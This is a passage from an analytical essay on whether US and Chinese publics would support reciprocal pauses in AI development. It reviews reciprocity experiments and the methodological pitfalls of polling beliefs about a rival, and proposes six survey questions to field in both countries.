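Both publics viewed a first move more favorably when the rival matched it, as people would if their willingness to cooperate depended on the rival's. But about 6 in 10 approved of their own country's handling even when the rival did not reciprocate, so a leader who made a small first move and got no response might survive politically. The experiment did not include a case in which neither country moved, so we can't tell whether people preferred a failed gesture to none.

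People in the country that had moved first judged a partial response hardly better than none. If the same is true for AI, and the United States paused training for a year while China paused for six months, Americans might see this as a Chinese refusal to reciprocate. Yet when their own country returned half of the rival's concession, 69 percent of Americans and 84 percent of Chinese approved. Each public judged its own half measures more generously than the rival's, which could cause trouble in any exchange of concessions that are hard to compare.

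The results also suggest that a Chinese first move would put more pressure on Washington than an American one would put on Beijing. American approval was 27 points lower when the United States refused to respond than when it responded in full. Chinese approval was only 7 points lower when China refused, and that 7-point gap could be due to chance.

It would be harder to win support for a first move in AI than in trade. Lower tariffs usually make goods cheaper at home, and a government can restore them if the other side does not respond. A country that paused AI development might not be able to recover the lost time. The payoff from restraining alone (S in the earlier table) is probably much worse in AI than in trade, at least for people who believe that a lead could be decisive.

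Americans also care about who gains more. In August 2018, researchers asked 850 of them about removing import limits in a way that would benefit both countries. Support dropped by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when respondents learned that the Chinese would gain more than Americans, and by 0.29 points when an unnamed country would gain more. People who fully expected China to comply with an AI agreement could still object to it for the same reason. Their objection would be to R, the payoff from joint restraint.

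The reason for a first move could matter too. In a 2015 experiment in China by Johnston and Quek, summarized by HKU, respondents judged a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose when the leader cited China's peaceful identity, the cost of conflict to its development or mediation by the United Nations, and fell when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. Chinese leaders might likewise find it easier to defend restraint on AI at home if it did not look like surrender to American pressure, which would be a problem for American officials who hope to use their lead to force concessions.

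Leaders may also overestimate the political risk of a first move. Kertzer and four colleagues compared surveys, conducted between 2004 and 2024, of 4,852 American foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The surveys were not about AI, but an official who misjudges the public this way could reject a first move that most voters would accept.

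### Stubborn feelings and changeable choices

Bell and Quek's results suggest that pessimism is hard to change, while the laboratory game and the trade experiment suggest that people respond to what a rival does. The two conclusions are compatible, partly because Bell and Quek measured how threatening the other country seemed, while the trade experiment measured approval of a policy. People can approve of matching a tariff cut and still find the other country threatening.

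An experiment by Chan and Quek (also summarized by HKU) supports this distinction. They tested methods the Chinese government uses to try to calm anti-foreign feeling. The methods made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it and were less effective with highly patriotic citizens. For an AI race, willingness to cooperate matters more than affection. But these citizens were hearing from their own government, and a foreign government would probably find it harder to persuade them.

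There is limited evidence that a rival's conduct changes what people expect it to do, rather than whether they approve of it. The evidence comes mainly from students playing for small sums and from the think-tank experiment with an invented country. Outside experiments, more Chinese people called the United States a friend after the tariff deal of May 2025, but that doesn't measure what they expected it to do. Still, no comparable experiment shows that argument alone makes people expect more restraint from a rival. The second of the two conclusions is therefore better supported, as long as it includes the finding that people who start with little trust are much harder to reassure.

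### Restraint in AI remains untested

No experiment seems to have described a Chinese or American pause in AI development and then asked people how likely it was to last. Researchers could fairly easily run one by telling one group that the rival had promised to stop training more powerful models, a second that it had stopped at a cost of billions of dollars, and a third that foreign inspectors had confirmed the halt. A comparison group would read nothing about a pause. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the rival would be holding back in two years, and say what their own country should do. If cost and inspection both mattered, the promise should raise the estimate least and the confirmed halt most.

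Researchers also don't seem to have tested whether accurate information about Chinese AI policy makes Americans less likely to expect a race. In 2019, Zhang and Dafoe suggested a related study of how factual information about both countries' AI capabilities affects public opinion.

Surveys taken before and after real events could also show whether pessimism about the rival can be changed. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in July 2026, but nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese AI researchers at both points to find out whether they took the pause as a sign of restraint. The companies largely resumed soon afterwards, so Chinese observers might have concluded that American restraint is possible, that it does not last, or both.

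## How well surveys can measure beliefs about a rival

An experiment on restraint in AI would need a good measure of what people expect the rival to do, and few existing polls have one. Survey researchers know roughly how large most of the possible errors are and how to reduce them. The hardest problem, which is more specific to this subject, is that nobody will find out whose expectations were right if neither country ever holds back.

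### Asking about the lead instead of the rival's conduct

The biggest mistake is to treat a question about which country is ahead in AI as a measure of what people expect the rival to do. In a Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent of Americans said China was ahead, but 74 percent of voters in 2024 had no trust in China's compliance. Using the Pew answers to measure distrust would also wrongly suggest that Democrats were the more distrustful party.

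To measure beliefs about a rival, pollsters have to ask what China would do under stated conditions and let people answer with a percentage, because the belief threshold is also a percentage. A bigger sample would not help if the questions lack these features.

Even when a question asks about the right belief, people who have no opinion will answer it. In Pew's poll, a third of respondents were not even sure which country was ahead. Suppose the same share have no idea whether China would comply, and the pollster offers only "yes" and "no". If they choose at random and 90 percent of the others say no, the poll will show 77 percent saying no. Guessing pulls results toward 50 percent, so it understates pessimism where pessimism is common and overstates it where it is rare.

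To check whether people have a settled belief about a rival, pollsters can offer a "not sure" option and ask the same people again a month later. Someone who puts the chance that the rival will race at 70 percent in March and 20 percent in April, with no relevant news in between, doesn't have a belief that could explain much about their choices.

### Forced choices, question order and sponsors' wording

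A poll that makes people choose between safety and speed can produce a lopsided result even if most of them want both. In the experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents chose between proposals and also rated each one separately. Across the seven countries, they chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent, whereas Fox News found splits of four to one among American voters. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because other features of the proposals also affected people's choices. In the separate ratings, even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many people who prefer safety don't oppose innovation.

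The order of questions can matter even more. In 1948, 37 percent of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters when they were asked that question first, compared with 73 percent when they were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) attributes such effects to a norm of evenhandedness, by which people who have thought about what they want from the other side find it unfair to refuse the same in return.

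Most order effects are smaller. A 1980 repeat of the reporters experiment found a considerably weaker effect. Stark and colleagues tested a similar pair of questions, about whether businesses and labor unions should be allowed to give money to political campaigns. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, support for business contributions was about four to six points higher when the question about unions came first. An AI poll could have the same problem, because Americans who have just said their own government would keep an agreement may feel they should give China some credit too. Pollsters can handle this by randomizing the order and publishing the results for each order.

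Sponsors can also get the answer they want by choosing the wording. The AI Policy Institute published both of its very different figures for a temporary ban on more powerful AI, but a less careful sponsor could have published only one. Two sponsors with opposite aims could each write a version of the question and put it to a random half of the same sample. The difference between the halves' answers would show how much the wording mattered.

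### What "slow down", "race" and "China" mean

Two of the polls that Hendrix compared differed by 22 points on whether AI companies should stop or slow down. The published margins of error (3.5 and 2.5 points) imply a margin of about 4 points for the difference, so chance cannot explain the gap. "Slow down" could mean a few weeks of extra testing before a product release or a two-year halt in training, and people who favor the first may oppose the second.

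The word "race" is no clearer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked survey respondents how likely it was that some country's advantage in AI would tilt the world toward authoritarianism. Their follow-up question should have covered the impact of the same event, but it was about the impact of "losing an AI race". These events are different, because the United States could lose a race to a democracy, or win one and become authoritarian itself.

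Answers may also depend on what respondents take "China" to mean. When Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, asked American foreign-policy professionals how warmly they felt toward China, some objected in interviews that they liked the country and its people but not its government. The 2024 compliance poll named the Chinese Communist Party, which may have drawn more distrust than "China" or "Chinese AI companies" would have. Nobody seems to have tested this. A better question would name both the actor and the act, for example by asking whether companies and government laboratories in China would stop training systems more powerful than today's for two years.

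### Sliders that start at zero

Researchers often collect percentages with an on-screen slider. Gruetzemacher and colleagues started theirs at zero, which research suggests pulls answers down. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg 2025) describes ten experiments by the marketing researchers Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, with nearly 23,000 participants. People who dragged a slider gave answers closer to the starting point than people who clicked buttons. On one question with a scale from 1 to 8, the average was 3.77 with the slider and 4.02 with buttons. The gap is about 4 percent of the scale's length, so a similar effect might lower an average estimate from 40 percent to 36.

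The direction of the bias would depend on the question's wording. A slider starting at zero would make people look too pessimistic if they were estimating the chance that China would keep to a limit, and too optimistic if they were estimating the chance that it would cheat. The bias might also be larger for some groups than others, because Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, in *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, found in two surveys of Italian students that the starting position seemed to matter more on smartphones.

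The obvious remedies have drawbacks. *Where Should I Start?*, which reports four experiments on starting positions, found that more people skipped questions with 101 possible answers when the slider stayed off the scale until they clicked. A text box isn't clearly better than a slider. *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses* (Simas, 2024) found that people who typed a number gave lower answers, and less accurate ones when there was a correct answer.

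A coarser scale looks more promising. In *Where Should I Start?*, more people chose 25, 50, 75 or 100 on a 101-point scale when it started at that position, but the starting position had no consistent effect on 21-point scales. A scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five has 21 points, and people's beliefs about Chinese restraint are unlikely to be more precise than that.

### Who takes part

Some pollsters recruit their panels offline by random sampling, so that nearly every adult has a chance of selection. Others use opt-in panels, which people join through advertisements or email lists, often for rewards. Opt-in panels are cheaper, and Pew Research Center has found that they can perform about as well as randomly recruited ones for some purposes, such as election polls. But opt-in panels attract people who click through surveys without reading them.

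Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured how common bogus respondents were in an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults. The survey included four trap questions, such as whether people had ever visited the International Space Station. Ten percent said they had, and 18 percent failed at least one of the four. Seven percent said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent in random samples in an earlier study.

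Removing everyone who fell for a trap cut that 7 percent to 1 percent, and a commercial screening service cut it to 2 percent. Keeping only people Mercer could find in voter records raised it to 12 percent. This method removed many honest respondents because they had refused to give their names and addresses.

Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic. In one comparison reported by the television station WPXI, 48 percent of young adults in an opt-in poll appeared to want abortion illegal or allowed only in special circumstances, while Pew's own survey found 26 percent who wanted it illegal. Bogus respondents could also have affected the 2024 compliance poll, an online survey in which 30 percent of Generation Z had no trust in China, compared with 89 percent of baby boomers and older people. If a fifth of the supposed members of Generation Z were bogus and all of them claimed to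 trust China, the share of real members with no trust would be 38 percent. Bogus answers could therefore explain some of the gap between the generations, but probably not most of it.

Weighting an unbalanced sample to correct it also makes its estimates less precise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' sample had 396 voters, but after it was weighted to resemble the electorate, it was only as informative as a random sample of about 140. The margin of error for a percentage near 50% would then be about 8 points instead of 5.

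The main difficulty in surveying experts is that few reply. Cerny and Truex emailed 7,841 people at American think tanks and research organizations, and 6.3 percent completed the survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues got replies from 1.5 percent of the AI researchers they contacted. With rates this low, a small difference in willingness to answer can distort the result. For example, if experts were evenly split between hopeful and pessimistic, but 2 percent of the hopeful ones replied and only 1 percent of the pessimistic ones, two-thirds of the responses would be hopeful.

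Only 11 percent of Cerny and Truex's respondents were Republicans or leaned that way. In the group used for the main results, weighting the answers by party, age and gender lowered the share who agreed that the United States should cooperate with China on shared concerns from 90 percent to 78 percent. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as an interest in cooperation that makes someone open the survey email. Researchers can reduce that problem with shorter questionnaires and persistent reminders, and by checking whether late respondents differ from early ones.

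### Answers that seem safe

People sometimes give a safe or approved answer instead of the one they believe, which scholars call preference falsification. Cerny and Truex looked for it in Washington by telling half of their respondents that the survey was anonymous and asking the other half to enter their names. Overall, asking for names made little difference. But about a fifth of respondents said that they or their colleagues had felt pressure to express certain views on China, and those people gave more hawkish answers when asked for their names. On several questions the shift was a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. Cerny and Truex call the result for this subgroup exploratory. It may understate the effect, because some people with friendlier views of China quit after seeing the request for a name.

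Chinese respondents have more to fear from giving an unwelcome answer, so researchers use list experiments to hide individual answers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people in China believe that the United States would keep an agreement to limit AI. A random half of the sample sees three harmless statements and says only how many are true, not which ones. The other half sees the same three statements plus the sensitive one. If the first half averages 1.4 true statements and the second 1.7, about 30 percent must agree with the added statement, but nobody can tell which individuals do.

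Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, ran two such surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people. Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people in 2018, soon after China abolished its presidential term limit.

| Statement | Agreement when asked directly | Agreement by list experiment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% | Carter and colleagues |
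| The government works for the people | 90–94% | About 65% | Carter and colleagues |
| China's system of government is the best | 85–89% | Just over 50% | Carter and colleagues |
| Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% | Nicholson and Huang |
| Trusts local government | 72% | 67% | Nicholson and Huang |
| Supports removing the term limit (excluding neutral answers) | 60% | 37% | Nicholson and Huang |

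Carter and colleagues think scholars should stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China. They suspect that even their list experiments did not remove all fear, because people worry about online surveillance. But Nicholson and Huang conclude that the high trust in the central government is largely genuine, and that some of the exaggeration comes from a wish to make a good impression. Earlier list experiments on trust in the central government or national leaders found gaps of 4 to 28 points.

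All of these statements are about China's own government. No list experiment on Chinese views of the United States or AI seems to exist, and it isn't obvious which way the bias would run. Suspicion of American motives is a safe opinion in China, so direct questions could exaggerate it. If they exaggerated it by 5 to 23 points, as in Nicholson and Huang's results, the 79 percent who told the Tsinghua think tank in 2025 that America wanted to contain China would really be between 56 and 74 percent, still a majority. But hope could become the safe answer when Xi is hosting an American president, and direct questions would then understate suspicion.

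List experiments are also imprecise. Nicholson and Huang's estimate of trust in the central government has a 95 percent confidence interval from 56 to 97 percent. Even with 2,000 respondents, the margin of error for a list experiment is typically about 9 points, compared with about 2 for a direct question. And the method estimates only the share of respondents who agree with a statement, so it can't show whether an individual puts the chance of American restraint at 20 or 60 percent.

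Neutral answers in Chinese surveys need careful interpretation. In the same survey, 464 people neither supported nor opposed removing the term limit when asked directly. The list experiment estimated support among them at 44 percent, and Nicholson and Huang infer that most were privately opposed. The margin of error is too wide to confirm this. Still, a Chinese respondent who is "not sure" about the United States may have an opinion and prefer to keep it private.

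### The same question in two languages

Comparing the two countries means asking the same questions in English and Chinese, but even a faithful translation doesn't guarantee comparable answers. Stark and colleagues repeated an American experiment on question order. In the original, people were less likely to support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they had just answered a question about serious birth defects. The effect was about 10 points in one American sample, 11 in Taiwan and 21 in Germany, and too small to detect in Japan. The same question order can therefore shift answers a lot in one country and hardly at all in another. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, attribute similar differences between countries in a question-wording effect to cultural values.

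In surveys about AI, the word "race" is hard to translate into Chinese. A translator could use *jingsai*, a contest, which also appears in the Chinese term for an arms race, or *jingzheng*, which means competition in general and sounds less alarming. Researchers could describe what each country would do instead of using the word. They could also randomly assign bilingual people to take the survey in one language or the other, to see whether the translation alone changes the answers.

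People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. To check this, researchers can ask respondents in both countries to rate the same invented country, such as one that has broken two of its last ten treaties. If Americans give it a 30 percent chance of keeping the next treaty and Chinese respondents give it 50 percent, some of the difference in how they rate each other probably comes from how they use the scale.

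### Why beliefs are harder to measure than preferences

If a voter says she would rather the United States held back, no later event can prove her wrong about what she wants, and how she votes may show whether she meant it. If she says there is a 20 percent chance that China would follow an American pause, she is making a claim about the world that nobody can check unless the pause happens. Even then, whatever China did would be little evidence of whether 20 percent was a better estimate than 60 percent.

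People may also adjust their beliefs to fit a policy they already favor. A person who wants the United States to win the AI race can justify racing by saying that China would cheat, and someone who fears AI can justify restraint by saying that China would cooperate. A pollster would then find a strong link between expectations and policy preferences, even if the expectations had no influence on the preferences. Asking about China before asking about policy might help a little. A better test is to change people's expectations experimentally and see whether their policy preferences change too.

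Researchers rarely ask people what they think the other side believes, so little is known about whether Americans know what the Chinese expect of them. Cerny and Truex's interviews suggest one way such beliefs could become inaccurate. Several foreign-policy professionals described presenting moderate proposals in the language of threat to make them more persuasive. One called the result "hawkflation". A Chinese analyst who relied on American experts' signed articles would then think those experts more hostile than they are, and might expect less restraint from the United States.

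### Scored forecasts and prediction markets

One way to discourage insincere answers is to pay people for accuracy. The standard method for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports r can expect a penalty of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r².

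The expected penalty is lowest when the reported probability r equals the expert's actual belief q, so experts do best by answering honestly. An expert who believes there is a 60 percent chance of Chinese restraint can expect a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60 percent, and 0.49 for saying 10 percent to sound tough.

Forecasts can be scored only if researchers can find out whether they came true. A forecast of what China would do if the United States paused cannot be scored until the United States pauses. Researchers could instead score forecasts of smaller events, such as whether China will use the new channel for reporting AI incidents within a year, and then give more weight to what accurate forecasters say about a pause. But reporting an accident is a much smaller concession than stopping development, so someone who is good at predicting whether China will report accidents may not be good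 at predicting whether it would pause.

A prediction market has the same problem, and its price can also mislead about what China would do if a president chose to pause. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if China pauses within six months of an American pause, and refunds the buyer if the United States never pauses. Relations between the countries are equally likely to be warm or tense. In warm times, there is a 20 percent chance that the United States pauses, and an 80 percent chance that China would follow. In tense times, the figures are 2 percent and 20 percent. Nearly all American pauses then happen in warm times, so the contract should trade at about 75 cents. But if a president decided to pause regardless of the state of relations, the chance that China would follow is only 50 percent. If restraint is worthwhile only when that chance is above two thirds, the market price would wrongly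 favor it.

Prediction markets on this subject would probably also have few traders, who might not want to tie up their money for years. A government could also buy contracts to influence the price. Even a perfect market would show the beliefs of traders, not those of voters or officials. Forecasts and markets are better for judging whether pessimism is justified than for measuring how common it is.

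Second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what others believe, are easier to check, at least when they are about the public. If researchers ask Americans what most people in China expect the United States to do, they can check the answers against a Chinese survey within weeks. They could also pay a small prize for the closest guesses.

### The same distrust in two publics

Even a perfect measure of distrust would not show how much distrust matters. Two publics could differ only in how many people of each type they contain, with 74 percent of conditional players in both expecting the rival to cheat, meaning they put the chance of its restraint below their own belief threshold.

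| | Public A | Public B |
|---|---|---|
| Would restrain regardless | 30% | 70% |
| Would race regardless | 20% | 20% |
| Conditional | 50% | 10% |
| Conditional players who expect cheating | 74% | 74% |
| Total support for restraint | 43% | 73% |
| Support if everyone trusted the rival | 80% | 80% |

In Public A, 30 percent would restrain regardless. The 26 percent of conditional players who trust the rival make up another 13 percent of the public, which brings support for restraint to 43 percent. In Public B, 70 percent would restrain regardless, and conditional players who trust the rival add less than 3 points. Distrust therefore reduces support for restraint by 37 points in Public A and by about 7 in Public B.

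Survey errors also matter much more in Public A than in Public B. Suppose the pollster left out a middle option, and only 54 percent of conditional players expected cheating. Actual support for restraint would then be 53 percent in Public A, a majority instead of a minority. In Public B it would rise only from 73 to 75 percent.

A pollster can't tell the two situations apart by measuring support alone. If only 14 percent of Public A's conditional players expected cheating, its support would be 73 percent, the same as Public B's. But a leader in Public A could lose most of that support if the rival broke a promise, while a leader in Public B would lose almost none. To tell the two publics apart, pollsters have to find out which type each respondent is.

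### Questions to ask in both countries

Six questions would cover most of what is missing. The table gives the American version, and the Chinese version would swap the two countries. All respondents would first read that a country "stops" if, for two years, its companies and government laboratories train no AI system more powerful than today's. They would give percentages in multiples of five and could always answer "not sure".

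| What it measures | Wording |
|---|---|
| Type, if the rival races | "Suppose it is certain that China will not stop. Should the United States stop or keep going?" |
| Type, if the rival restrains | "Suppose it is certain that China will stop. Should the United States stop or keep going?" |
| Expected conduct if one's own side races | "If the United States keeps going, how likely is it that China will stop?" |
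| Conditional expectation without an agreement | "If the United States stops first, how likely is it that China will stop too?" |
| Conditional expectation with inspections | "If both countries agree to stop and allow inspections, how likely is it that China will stop for the full two years?" |
| Second-order belief | "If China stopped first, how likely would most people in China think it was that the United States would stop too?" |

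The first two answers show the respondent's type. A conditional player would keep going in the first case and stop in the second, while the other two types would give the same answer both times. Few people should choose the remaining combination, stopping only if China races, so it is a useful check for careless answers. People who answer at random should split evenly among the four combinations, so if 5 percent of respondents give this one, as many as 20 percent may have been guessing.

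The gap between the third and fourth answers shows how much people think their own country's restraint would influence the rival. An American who answers 10 percent to both thinks a US pause would not change what China does. One who answers 10 and then 50 percent thinks a pause would make a real difference, although 50 percent is still below the two-thirds threshold. The gap between the fourth and fifth answers shows how much of the distrust inspections could remove.

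Researchers can compare answers to the sixth question with the other country's answers to the fourth. If Americans guess that most people in China would put the chance of American restraint at 20 percent, but the typical Chinese answer is 50 percent, Americans are underestimating how much the Chinese trust them to show restraint.

The two surveys should run in the same weeks because opinion can shift quickly. Kafura and colleagues found that Chinese views of the United States improved after a single trade announcement. In China, the first two questions are the most sensitive because they ask people what their own government should do. A random part of the Chinese sample could answer them in list form, reporting only how many statements on a list they agree with. This would show whether the direct answers were sincere without revealing how any individual answered.
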